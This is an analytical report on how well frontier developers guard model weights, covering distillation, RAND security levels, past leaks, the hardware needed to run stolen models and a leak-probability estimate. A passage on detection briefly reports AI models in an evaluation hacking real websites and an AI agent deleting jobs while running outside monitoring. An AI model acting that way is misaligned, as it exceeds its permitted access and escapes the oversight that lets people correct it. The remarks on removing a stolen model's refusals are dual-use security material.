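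Anthropic also tested its defences by training student models on Claude's transcripts with and without the defences applied. According to ai.rud.is, summarising the reasoning and other visible working clearly reduced the student models' gains in coding and cyber skills, while the results for biology were mixed. In July the full set of defences covered only Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

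GLM-5.3 may be an example of partial transfer. Before its release, according to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers wrote security puzzles based on public vulnerabilities and collected solutions from another American developer's best model. They had first tried Fable, but gave up because its cyber safeguards made the results worse. This could help explain how Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's cyber skills so quickly without changing its base model. GLM-5.3 was still well behind the best closed models at building exploits.

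### Why a leak would come on top of distillation

Estimates of the open-weight lag already include the effect of distillation. Epoch AI and AISI measure how well open-weight models perform when they come out, whatever their developers trained them on. If distillation saved Z.ai two months on GLM-5.3, the 4.7-month head start that Mythos Preview gave defenders already reflects that saving, and subtracting another two months would count it twice.

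A leak is different because the lag estimates come from a period in which no frontier model's weights are known to have become public. If open-weight developers would normally catch up with a closed model after $L$ months, and its weights become public $T$ months after its release, uncontrolled users have to wait only

$$\min(L, T)$$

months. Distillation helps to determine $L$ but has no effect on $T$.

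Distillation also takes time, because the developer has to get access to the closed model, collect answers, train on them and release the result. Restricting access to the model makes this delay longer. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. A stolen copy would have all of the model's abilities immediately. The thief could also distil it more easily, since they would have its full probabilities and reasoning and nobody could ban their account. A theft could therefore shorten the lag for later open-weight models even if the thief never published the weights.

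The measured lag will be a poor guide if distillation becomes much easier or harder. Better defences against distillation would probably lengthen the lag, and Z.ai's failure with Fable suggests that they can work. But they could also make theft more likely. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes off other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

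## How well frontier developers guard their weights

No one is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Developers may have guarded them well, or capable attackers may not have seriously tried, or may have succeeded without anyone noticing. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic could keep out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government, so good security is hard to rely on as the explanation.

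### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for rating how well developers guard their weights. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to their money, skills, staff and existing access. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which should stop attackers of that class and below.

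| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, capable groups with other priorities | Good industry practice everywhere, weights only on servers |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Few people and few programs that can reach the weights |
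| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | Critical protections in hardware instead of software |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A handful of operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It compiled 38 ways of getting at weights, from hacking to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It then assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which attackers could realistically use the method it blocks. Eight of the methods are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for states. A developer that worries only about criminals can ignore those eight, but moving from SL3 to SL4 requires new kinds of defence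 to block them, as well as more of the old ones.

RAND also asks for independent layers of security, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces another. SL3 needs two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If an attacker has a probability $q$ of getting through each of $k$ layers, and the layers really are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is

$$q^k.$$

With $q = 0.5$, this is 25% for two layers, about 6% for four and 0.4% for eight. The value of $q$ is only illustrative, and real layers are rarely fully independent. States are also the attackers most likely to have software flaws that nobody else knows about, so RAND wants many layers at the top of the scale.

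A single security rating can hide weaknesses in parts of a developer's defences. RAND warns that spending more on protection against hacking does not make up for gaps in physical security or the handling of staff, and one forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine could make the other protections useless. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though this would probably become rarer. RAND does not allow this at SL2 or above.

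RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over the details of SL3, but they disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The definition of SL5 reflects this doubt, since it describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most such operations.

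### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how the two companies protect their systems, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the laboratories say about risk and what they spend on security. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story in detail.

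Anthropic disputed this description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times story, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable up to a point. An outside reviewer can interview staff and read published policies, but can't check whether a control works or whether an old copy of the weights still exists somewhere, so the true level could be higher or lower than the rating. "At or just below" is also a vague result, and secondhand accounts have already made it less clear. The summary at the top of *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3, while the article itself puts them "at or below" it.

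But the important part of the rating, that neither company has reached SL4, does not depend on RAND's access. Anthropic had made much the same admission about itself in its August 2026 risk report. According to ai.rud.is, the report describes the company's protections as designed to stop cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic writes that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop such attackers.

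This description is also very close to "at or just below SL3". Anthropic aims to stop most of the attackers in RAND's OC3 category. The main difference is that OC3 includes insiders in general, while Anthropic leaves out sophisticated ones. That exception applies to few people if "sophisticated" means only a trained spy with deep technical access, but it could apply to many if it means anyone with authorised access to systems that process the weights, including staff at the cloud companies whose computers Anthropic uses.

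The report lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, a list of permitted programs, monitoring for unusual activity, and limits on how fast data can leave the network. Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of the ten and does not identify which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strong the controls are, though Anthropic has good reason not to publish its weaknesses. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but, according to thezvi, had not done so.

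The limit on outgoing data works because the file is so large. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte would take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{6}} = 8 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 93 days. The difficulty is that a model with millions of users legitimately sends out a great deal of data, and researchers need to move large files. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about this control. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap in practice, and others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

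### What the developers have committed to

Most large developers promise some protection for weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found security measures for weights in 11 developers' policies. The policies usually require stronger security once a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning that it can do something sufficiently dangerous.

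Anthropic protects its more dangerous models with a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is separate from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists controls against weight theft as part of ASL-3, alongside classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the current policy requires protection against insider threats. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and its recommendations name RAND's SL4. The company is therefore at least one level short of the standard it recommends for the industry.

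The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 is surprisingly low for the first group, because a model that is very good at hacking is an obvious target for criminal syndicates and intelligence agencies, and RAND did not design SL2 to stop either of them.

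OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, requires any model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity to have security controls that meet a "High" standard. OpenAI had not yet specified the controls for "Critical" capability, and it committed to halting further development of any model that reached this threshold until it had specified them.

Each developer writes its own policy, decides when a model has crossed a threshold, and can revise the rules. thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Anthropic or another lab will change the threshold or find another way around it. The policies are reasonable evidence of what the companies think they should do, but weaker evidence of how secure the weights are, as the difference between Anthropic's recommendation and its admission shows.

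### Why the weights are getting harder to protect

Anthropic's August report names three trends that will make theft harder to prevent, and none of them is specific to Anthropic.

Because demand for AI keeps growing, developers are renting capacity from more providers and bringing new data centres into use, and some of these sites have less mature security than others. Every site that answers users' requests needs a working copy of the weights, so developers have to defend all of them against attackers who can look for the weakest. Spreading the weights across many sites also works against one of RAND's basic recommendations, to keep them on a small number of closely monitored systems.

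Attackers are also becoming more capable, partly because they have AI models too. An earlier RAND study found that AI gave people no statistically significant help with offensive hacking tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026, AI agents had made these skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a similar change in real attacks, with adversaries working faster and across more targets with fewer resources. The attackers in its cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on its strongest models, so the change did not require access to the most capable systems.

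A security rating can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. RAND matched its defences to what each class of attacker could do in 2024, and cautioned that the feasibility of some methods might change substantially. If a criminal group with good AI agents can now do what only an intelligence agency could do then, measures that once met SL3 may no longer stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. Defenders also benefit from AI, but Anthropic expects model capabilities to improve faster than defences mature.

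The last trend is a growing incentive to steal weights. As Anthropic closes off false accounts, resellers and distillation, theft becomes more attractive relative to the alternatives, though no easier. Would-be thieves can still wait, since an open-weight model of similar ability will probably appear within months. Theft therefore appeals most to those for whom a few months matter a great deal, such as a government in a conflict or a developer trying to keep up with the frontier.

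Recent work on encryption gives governments another reason to steal model weights. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report on the Financial Times story, adds that US authorities did not consider the threat immediate or widespread, and describes the practice of collecting encrypted messages now to decrypt them later. A state that stole a model capable of making such discoveries might be able to repeat them and read messages it had already intercepted. It would also want to keep the theft secret, because its targets would change their encryption sooner if they knew.

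### What stronger protection would cost

Mehta reports Rosen as saying that to move from SL3 to SL4, companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can access. These measures could slow the development of new models. A researcher who can now start an experiment on a model in minutes might need someone else's approval, a special terminal and an interface that allows only certain operations.

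RAND expects SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels. At the most critical points, the developer can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware, which may mean setting up data centres differently. RAND's experts agreed that confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted and protected even while working on it, would be a major improvement and was feasible in the near term. It was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

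Limiting the number of people with access to the weights involves a particularly painful trade-off between security and research. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless this number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the model through a narrow interface that makes the weights hard to copy. This would hinder research less, though someone has to build the interface and check it for flaws.

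SL5 conflicts with selling AI over the internet. RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practice were enough to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. In 2024, it called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Two years later, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* was still in its first revision. A developer could more easily isolate a model it does not sell, but much of the difficulty remains if its own researchers use the model every day, as they often do.

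Nobody has published a reliable timetable. RAND wrote in 2024 that some of the work could take years and that developers should start immediately. About two and a half years later, the two companies in the Financial Times story were still around SL3. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies the same scale to the techniques behind AI models. It advises any organisation that might need the top two levels to start planning now for the slowest items, such as buildings, staff vetting and supplier verification. Either company seems unlikely to reach SL4 before the end of 2027. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cyber skills, so several generations of frontier models will probably be released and superseded by then under protection that a capable state could defeat.

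A company that accepts these costs alone may also fall behind competitors that do not. This is a good argument for legal requirements, which Neuberger supports. She told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to help by giving companies classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, neither of which they can buy.

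### Whether the public would learn of a theft

A developer can disclose a theft only after noticing it, and RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The absence of a confirmed theft is therefore much better evidence that criminals haven't stolen weights than that states haven't, because criminals would probably sell or publish what they took.

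Anthropic's record gives some reason to doubt that a developer would notice a theft quickly. It learned of the contractors' access to Mythos Preview from an outside tip. thezvi describes another case, in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. ai.rud.is reports that an AI agent on a cluster with very sensitive resources deleted a large number of jobs while running outside the company's monitoring, and that staff found out because the jobs were gone. Copying a file would not leave that kind of evidence. These failures involved the monitoring of AI models, and the controls on weights may well be better, but they are still relevant because the same company runs both.

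The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how slowly insider theft can come to light. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to prosecutors, Ding began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the systems that link them into supercomputers. Google began investigating him in December 2023, about 19 months after the first copies, and the public learned of the case when he was indicted the following March.

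The charges concerned trade secrets other than model weights, so the case is an imperfect guide to how well weights are guarded. A few thousand pages are easy to carry out unnoticed, but a terabyte of weights is large enough to trigger an alarm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly distinguish weights, which a developer can keep on a few secured servers, from technical know-how, which is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. Know-how can be just as valuable to a rival. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so stolen techniques could help an open-weight developer catch up even if the weights stayed safe.

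If a developer discovered a theft of weights, US state law might not require it to tell anyone. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A spy who secretly copied a model would cause no injury that the developer could identify, so the theft would probably fall outside the definition. SB 53 does require large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but this does not tell the public when those defences fail.

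New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 listed theft of weights as a reportable incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That would have covered many more thefts than the wording of California's SB 53. Later amendments brought the law much closer to SB 53, so it probably has the same gap.

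Even a report to the authorities might not reach the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. There are sensible reasons for this, because a detailed public report could help other attackers, and companies might report less if everything became public. But defenders outside the developer and the government would not know that their head start had ended.

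They would have particular trouble if the developer had never released the stolen model. thezvi reports that Anthropic does not intend to release an internal model, known only as "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. If a thief used such a model in an attack, the victims might think the attacker had just become more skilled.

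## What it takes to turn a stolen model into uncontrolled use

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights starts with a very large file and no users. For the public to use the model, someone has to publish the file, people have to find the hardware and software to run it, and copies have to survive attempts to remove them. All of this has to happen before an open-weight model of the same quality makes the stolen one unnecessary.

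### Who would publish stolen weights

A state that steals a model for espionage, weapons research or its own AI programme gains more if nobody else has it and the developer doesn't know about the theft. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, adds that it would harm a state's diplomatic relations if the world learned it had stolen an American frontier model. The developer could easily recognise a published copy. A state might still publish the weights to damage a rival country's companies, but it would give up its own advantage.

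It is not obvious how criminals would make money from a stolen model. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in a processor's memory, warns that a competitor could serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost". Banerjee thinks that even a state would struggle to compete on price with a developer that has far more chips. Banerjee's view is more convincing for a public service, because a thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for every answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if future models use much more computing power per answer, running a stolen model at scale would cost far more than training it did.

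A criminal group could more easily use the model for its own attacks, or sell it. Banerjee imagines states paying $100 million or more, but doubts that weights are worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind. The group could also demand a ransom from the developer. This plan is the most likely to end in publication because it depends on a threat to publish.

A disgruntled employee could release a model's weights without finding a buyer. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's report on weight security, says that bribery, extortion or ideology could lead a trusted employee to take the weights. A bribed employee would probably hand them over privately, while one who believes that AI should be open may publish them. The main deterrent is that few people have access, so the developer would have a short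 list of suspects.

Enthusiasts take a model solely to publish it, as apparently happened in the LLaMA and Mistral leaks. Nevo says that amusement is a surprisingly common motive among less capable attackers. But these attackers are also the least likely to get into a frontier developer's systems, and Banerjee considers a theft by open-source activists very unlikely unless AI gives attackers a large advantage over defenders. In general, the people most able to steal a frontier model have the least reason to publish it. Insiders are the main exception, because they may have both the access and the motive.

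### The Shadow Brokers as a precedent

A thief who wants to keep the weights private has to protect them from other thieves. The US National Security Agency (NSA) failed to protect its own hacking tools, and in August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish some of them. Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, dated the material to around 2013, so someone had probably held it for about three years.

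The group first tried to sell the rest. It asked for 10,000 bitcoins, then worth about $7.8 million, and received 10, according to VICE's *NSA Exploit Peddlers The Shadow Brokers Call It Quits*. In January 2017 it announced it was giving up. On 14 April it published a large collection for free, including EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows.

Attackers used EternalBlue in the WannaCry ransomware on 12 May, 28 days after it leaked. International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* reports that WannaCry hit machines in more than 150 countries, including some in hospitals, and that other criminals had been using the exploit since April to mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers. NotPetya, another destructive attack, followed on 27 June. Each attack caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

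Defenders had time to patch their systems before WannaCry, but many did not. Goodin reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft* that the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March, 59 days before the attack, but the NSA did not tell the public how serious the flaw was.

An espionage group that kept a similar tool to itself harmed far fewer people than the criminals who got theirs from a public download. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes how the group, which Axios links to China, was using a version of one NSA tool by March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs. Symantec found it in attacks on a handful of organisations, apparently meant to steal information, and the public did not learn of this until 2019. The group may not have stolen anything, since Symantec thinks it could have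 rebuilt the tool after observing an NSA attack.

Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or why they published the tools. Schneier thought a whistleblower would have acted sooner and released documents instead of code, criminals would have used the tools themselves, and a state would have gained more by keeping them secret. The tools were published anyway, so stolen weights might be too, even if publishing them looks irrational.

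Stolen weights would be less dangerous than EternalBlue in some ways. An exploit is a small file that almost any computer can run, while a frontier model needs expensive hardware. A model would also have been nearly worthless after a three-year delay. But a patch closed the flaw that EternalBlue used, whereas a stolen model could keep finding new ones after each fix. After a theft, the developer could at least warn software maintainers about the flaws its model had already found.

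### How much memory a stolen model needs

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in memory. If a model has $N$ weights and stores each in $b$ bits, they take up

$$\frac{N \times b}{8} \text{ bytes}.$$

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the German site KIberblick that also lists the sizes of most of the published files. A guide also titled *GLM-5.3*, from the software company Unsloth, recommends the 2-bit file in the table.

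| Nominal bits per weight | Calculated size | Published file | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,506 GB | 1,508 GB | Two servers with eight H200 chips each |
| 8 | 753 GB | 801 GB | One such server |
| 2 | 188 GB | 239 GB | A desktop computer with 256 GB of memory |
| 1 | 94 GB | 217 GB | The same desktop, with more room to spare |

The formula works almost perfectly at 16 bits and badly at 1 or 2. The smallest file actually uses an average of

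$$\frac{217 \times 8}{753} \approx 2.3 \text{ bits per weight},$$

so "1-bit" is only a label. Quantisation does the most damage in certain parts of a model, and whoever prepares the file stores those parts more precisely. Atomic Chat's *How to Run GLM-5.3 Locally* describes a layout in which most of the compression falls on the experts, which process only some of the tokens. The model also needs some working memory. Unsloth's guide puts the total at 223 GB for the smallest version and 810 GB for the 8-bit one.

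An ordinary home computer, with perhaps 16 or 32 GB of memory, can't hold any of these files, but an expensive one can. KIberblick calculates that a Mac Studio with 512 GB, which costs a little over €10,000, could just about load a 467 GB version at around 4 bits. According to a page on Hugging Face, the smallest version of GLM-5.2, a model of the same size, ran on a 256 GB Mac Studio at about 21.6 tokens per second. That is nearly 1.9 million tokens a day, which is plenty for one person. A desktop can run this fast because the model uses only about 40 billion of its weights for each token.

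Quantisation saves memory but lowers quality somewhat. According to test results in Unsloth's guide, the smallest version of GLM-5.3 predicts the same most likely next token as the original about 73% of the time, compared with 94% for the 467 GB version. A different token is not always worse, but mistakes can build up over a long task, so heavy quantisation would probably impair a cyberattack with dozens of steps more than a short answer.

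A rented server avoids most of this loss. Thunder Compute's *How to Run GLM-5.2 Locally with Unsloth* recommends eight H200 chips for the 8-bit version. It suggests that eight might also be enough at 16 bits, but eight H200s have only 1,128 GB of memory in total, so that version needs a second server. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, one server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. A criminal group could afford that, and a hobbyist could rent one for an afternoon. Only serving the model to large numbers of people would require a data centre.

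KIberblick argues that an attacker who can afford this hardware could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model, so the release of GLM-5.3 lowered the barrier to attacks less than the headlines suggested. This is reasonable for models that anyone can subscribe to, but it does not apply to a stolen copy of a restricted model such as Mythos Preview, because the attacker could not have bought access to it.

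### How large closed models are

The total number of weights in a model determines how much memory a thief needs, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish it for their closed frontier models. Outsiders can try to estimate it from prices and speeds, but these depend more on how many weights the model uses for each token than on the total. Open-weight models are the best-documented comparison, and one of them, Kimi K2, had reached a trillion weights in 2025. A closed frontier model could plausibly have several times as many, or fewer.

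A stolen model with five trillion weights would take up 10 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 5 terabytes at 8 bits. The 8-bit version would fill five of the servers described above, at about $88,000 a month. Even at 2.3 bits per weight, the model would need 1.4 terabytes, nearly three times the memory of the largest Mac Studio mentioned here. Size could keep a stolen frontier model off home computers for some time, but it would hardly slow down a state or a well-funded company.

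The thief also needs software that can run the model, and the decryption key if the developer encrypted the weights. Nevo says it isn't always possible to work out a model's exact architecture from its weights, though he considers this a small problem compared with training a model. Even for GLM-5.3, whose design is public, Atomic Chat warned users that they would need a version of llama.cpp that supported it. Volunteers with a stolen, undocumented model would have more to work out, unless the thief had also taken the developer's code. This work might delay public use by days or weeks.

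### How far the file would spread

A torrent can distribute even a file of this size. At 100 megabits per second, the full version of GLM-5.3 takes about 34 hours to download and the smallest version takes less than five. The first upload can be slower. At 20 megabits per second, uploading one complete copy of the full version would take a week, and the developer might notice the torrent in that time.

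Takedown notices work better against websites than against torrents, as Meta found after the LLaMA leak. The developer of a stolen frontier model would probably act faster than Meta did and get more help from the authorities. It could also use trade-secret law, which in the United States can apply to people who knowingly use a secret that someone else stole. But once the weights are widely available, a court might decide they are no longer secret.

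The law is likely to have more effect on companies that run models for paying customers. These companies have known addresses and money to lose, and the largest do business with the developers. They already have to check the terms of open-weight models. GLM-5.3's licence, for example, requires hosting businesses with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a safety review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. A stolen model comes with no valid licence, so most established hosts would presumably refuse to offer it.

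This reluctance depends on the developer objecting. Mistral treated the leak of its model as a joke, and Featherless AI was still listing that model more than two years later. Less scrupulous businesses might offer a stolen model even if its developer objected, since the resellers that Anthropic accused of supplying Claude to Chinese laboratories were already ignoring Anthropic's terms.

If established hosts refuse to offer the model, most people who just want to try it on a website for a few minutes will go without. Attackers with some money and technical skill can still rent chips and run the model themselves, because cloud companies don't normally check which model a customer is running. Limits on distribution therefore reduce the total number of users much more than the number of dangerous users.

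Stolen weights would also lack the help that an open release gets from other companies. Z.ai gave Unsloth early access to GLM-5.3, so quantised versions came out on the same day as the weights. After a theft, volunteers would have to make these versions, although the first public copy may already be quantised, as it was in the Mistral leak.

### How quickly a stolen model loses value

The holder of a stolen model doesn't receive the developer's later training, corrections or software tools, and has to make any improvements independently. Meanwhile, other models overtake it. If open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up and the thief needs a month to get the stolen model working, only three to six months of advantage remain, even if the theft took place on the day of release.

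The advantage can disappear even sooner for people with limited hardware. GLM-5.3-Flash came out 72 days after GLM-5.2 and has less than half as many weights, but Unsloth says it performs better. Its smallest version runs in 102 GB of memory. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. Someone who can't afford to run a stolen frontier model may do almost as well by waiting for a smaller model.

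Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the release of better models limits the value of stolen weights. Nevo agreed that it matters for competition between countries, although a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. He thought it mattered much less for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after the developer has released a better one. In cybersecurity, defenders can gradually fix the flaws that an old model can find, but some will be slow. Symantec saw attackers using Buckeye's tools until at least September 2018, 18 months after Microsoft had patched one of the two flaws the tools relied on.

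A stolen model's safeguards are weakest from the first day, because only its trained refusals come with the file, and the thief can remove those with further training. Retraining every weight of a model the size of GLM-5.3 typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 12 terabytes in total. Training a small add-on while leaving the original weights unchanged takes little more memory than running the model.

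A developer can build in a protection that is harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added later, though it may also weaken useful abilities. It would still protect the public after a theft, but a developer that expects to keep its weights secret has less reason to accept this drawback.

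## What the cases have in common and how likely an early leak is

In six cases up to December 2026, a model's weights became public against the developer's plans, or seem to have. The last column of the table gives estimates of how much sooner the public had a model of that quality as a result.

| Model | How the weights got out | Published? | Distance behind the best closed model | Time gained |
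|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Apparently through academics with early access | Yes | Not measured | At least 5 days |
| NovelAI's image model, October 2022 | Outsiders broke into the company's systems | Yes | Little or none for anime-style pictures | Probably a few months at most |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Someone used an approved researcher's download link | Yes | 11 to 15 months | About 4.5 months |
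| Mistral's early model, January 2024 | A customer's employee uploaded it | Yes, in quantised form | More than 10 months | About a week |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Unknown | Reportedly | 2.3 months | 1 day |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Probably an early upload by OpenAI | Perhaps not in full | 3.5 months | 4 days at most |

Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked after their developers gave the weights to people outside the company. Only NovelAI is known to have lost its weights in a break-in, and it was a young company that had apparently left them accessible from its code repository. Wide sharing, mistakes and weak security therefore explain the cases whose cause is known, and none of those cases required a skilled attack on a well-defended developer.

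None of the six cases gave the public a leading closed language model either. Llama 3.1 405B came closest in ability, but Meta published it the day after it leaked. NovelAI's model was closed and among the best of its kind, but it generated only images.

The time gained depended mostly on how soon someone else would have published an equally good model. LLaMA and the Mistral model were both roughly a year behind the closed frontier, but the LLaMA leak gave the public an equally good model several months early. The Mistral leak did so by only about a week, because Alibaba was already about to release Qwen1.5. The time gained from LLaMA is also close to the full lag between open and closed models today, so a leading closed model that leaked on the day of its release would reach the public early by about as much, but it would be far more dangerous.

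Two incidents in 2026 began in similar ways, but neither is known to have leaked any weights. In May, a criminal group called TeamPCP stole 450 code repositories from Mistral. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes about 5 gigabytes of internal code for training, testing and delivering models. The group wanted about $25,000 and threatened to publish everything for free if nobody paid. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that the stolen data also included training data. Mistral confirmed a breach through a contaminated software development kit but said its core systems were unaffected.

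Five gigabytes could hold only about 2.5 billion weights at two bytes each, so the files can't have included a complete large model. But the thieves were willing to publish, and they had reached the same kind of storage as NovelAI's intruders. If a developer keeps weights in such storage, a fairly ordinary code theft can also leak the model.

The other incident was the contractors' access to Claude Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group found the model by guessing its location. As in the Mistral leak, the weak point was an outside company, but the contractors could only use the model and did not have a copy of its weights.

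### Estimating the chance of a leak within one lag

No leading closed language model is known to have leaked publicly, so there is no average to calculate. But several years without a leak limit how common such leaks can be. The estimate below is a simple illustration, not a published forecast.

Suppose that public leaks of leading closed models happen at random, at a constant average rate of $r$ per year across all developers. The chance of getting through a period of $t$ years without one is then $e^{-rt}$. If the open-weight lag is $L$ years, the chance of at least one leak within a single lag is

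$$1-e^{-rL}.$$

The next step is to find plausible values for $r$. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and from then until December 2026, a period of 3.75 years, no such leak is known. If leaks were very frequent, this would be an unlikely run of luck. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run this long would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-3.75r}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r=\frac{\ln 20}{3.75}\approx\frac{3}{3.75}=0.8.$$

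For a central estimate, zero divided by 3.75 would be too optimistic, because it would make a leak impossible. A common statistical convention is to add half an event to the count, which gives

$$r=\frac{0.5}{3.75}\approx 0.13,$$

or one leak every seven and a half years.

Five months is a reasonable central estimate of the lag between open and closed models. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across general capabilities in the first part of 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills. Bengio and colleagues put the general lag at up to about a year, so twelve months can serve as a high estimate.

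The expected head start takes one more step. If a leak comes after a time $T$, the head start is whichever is shorter, $T$ or $L$. Its average is the sum, over every moment up to $L$, of the chance that no leak has happened yet:

$$\int_0^L e^{-rt}\,dt=\frac{1-e^{-rL}}{r}.$$

| | Central rate (0.13 a year) | Upper bound (0.8 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak within a 5-month lag | 5% | 28% |
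| Expected head start with a 5-month lag | 4.9 months | 4.3 months |
| Chance of a leak within a 12-month lag | 12% | 55% |
| Expected head start with a 12-month lag | 11.2 months | 8.3 months |
| Chance of at least one leak in three years | 33% | 91% |

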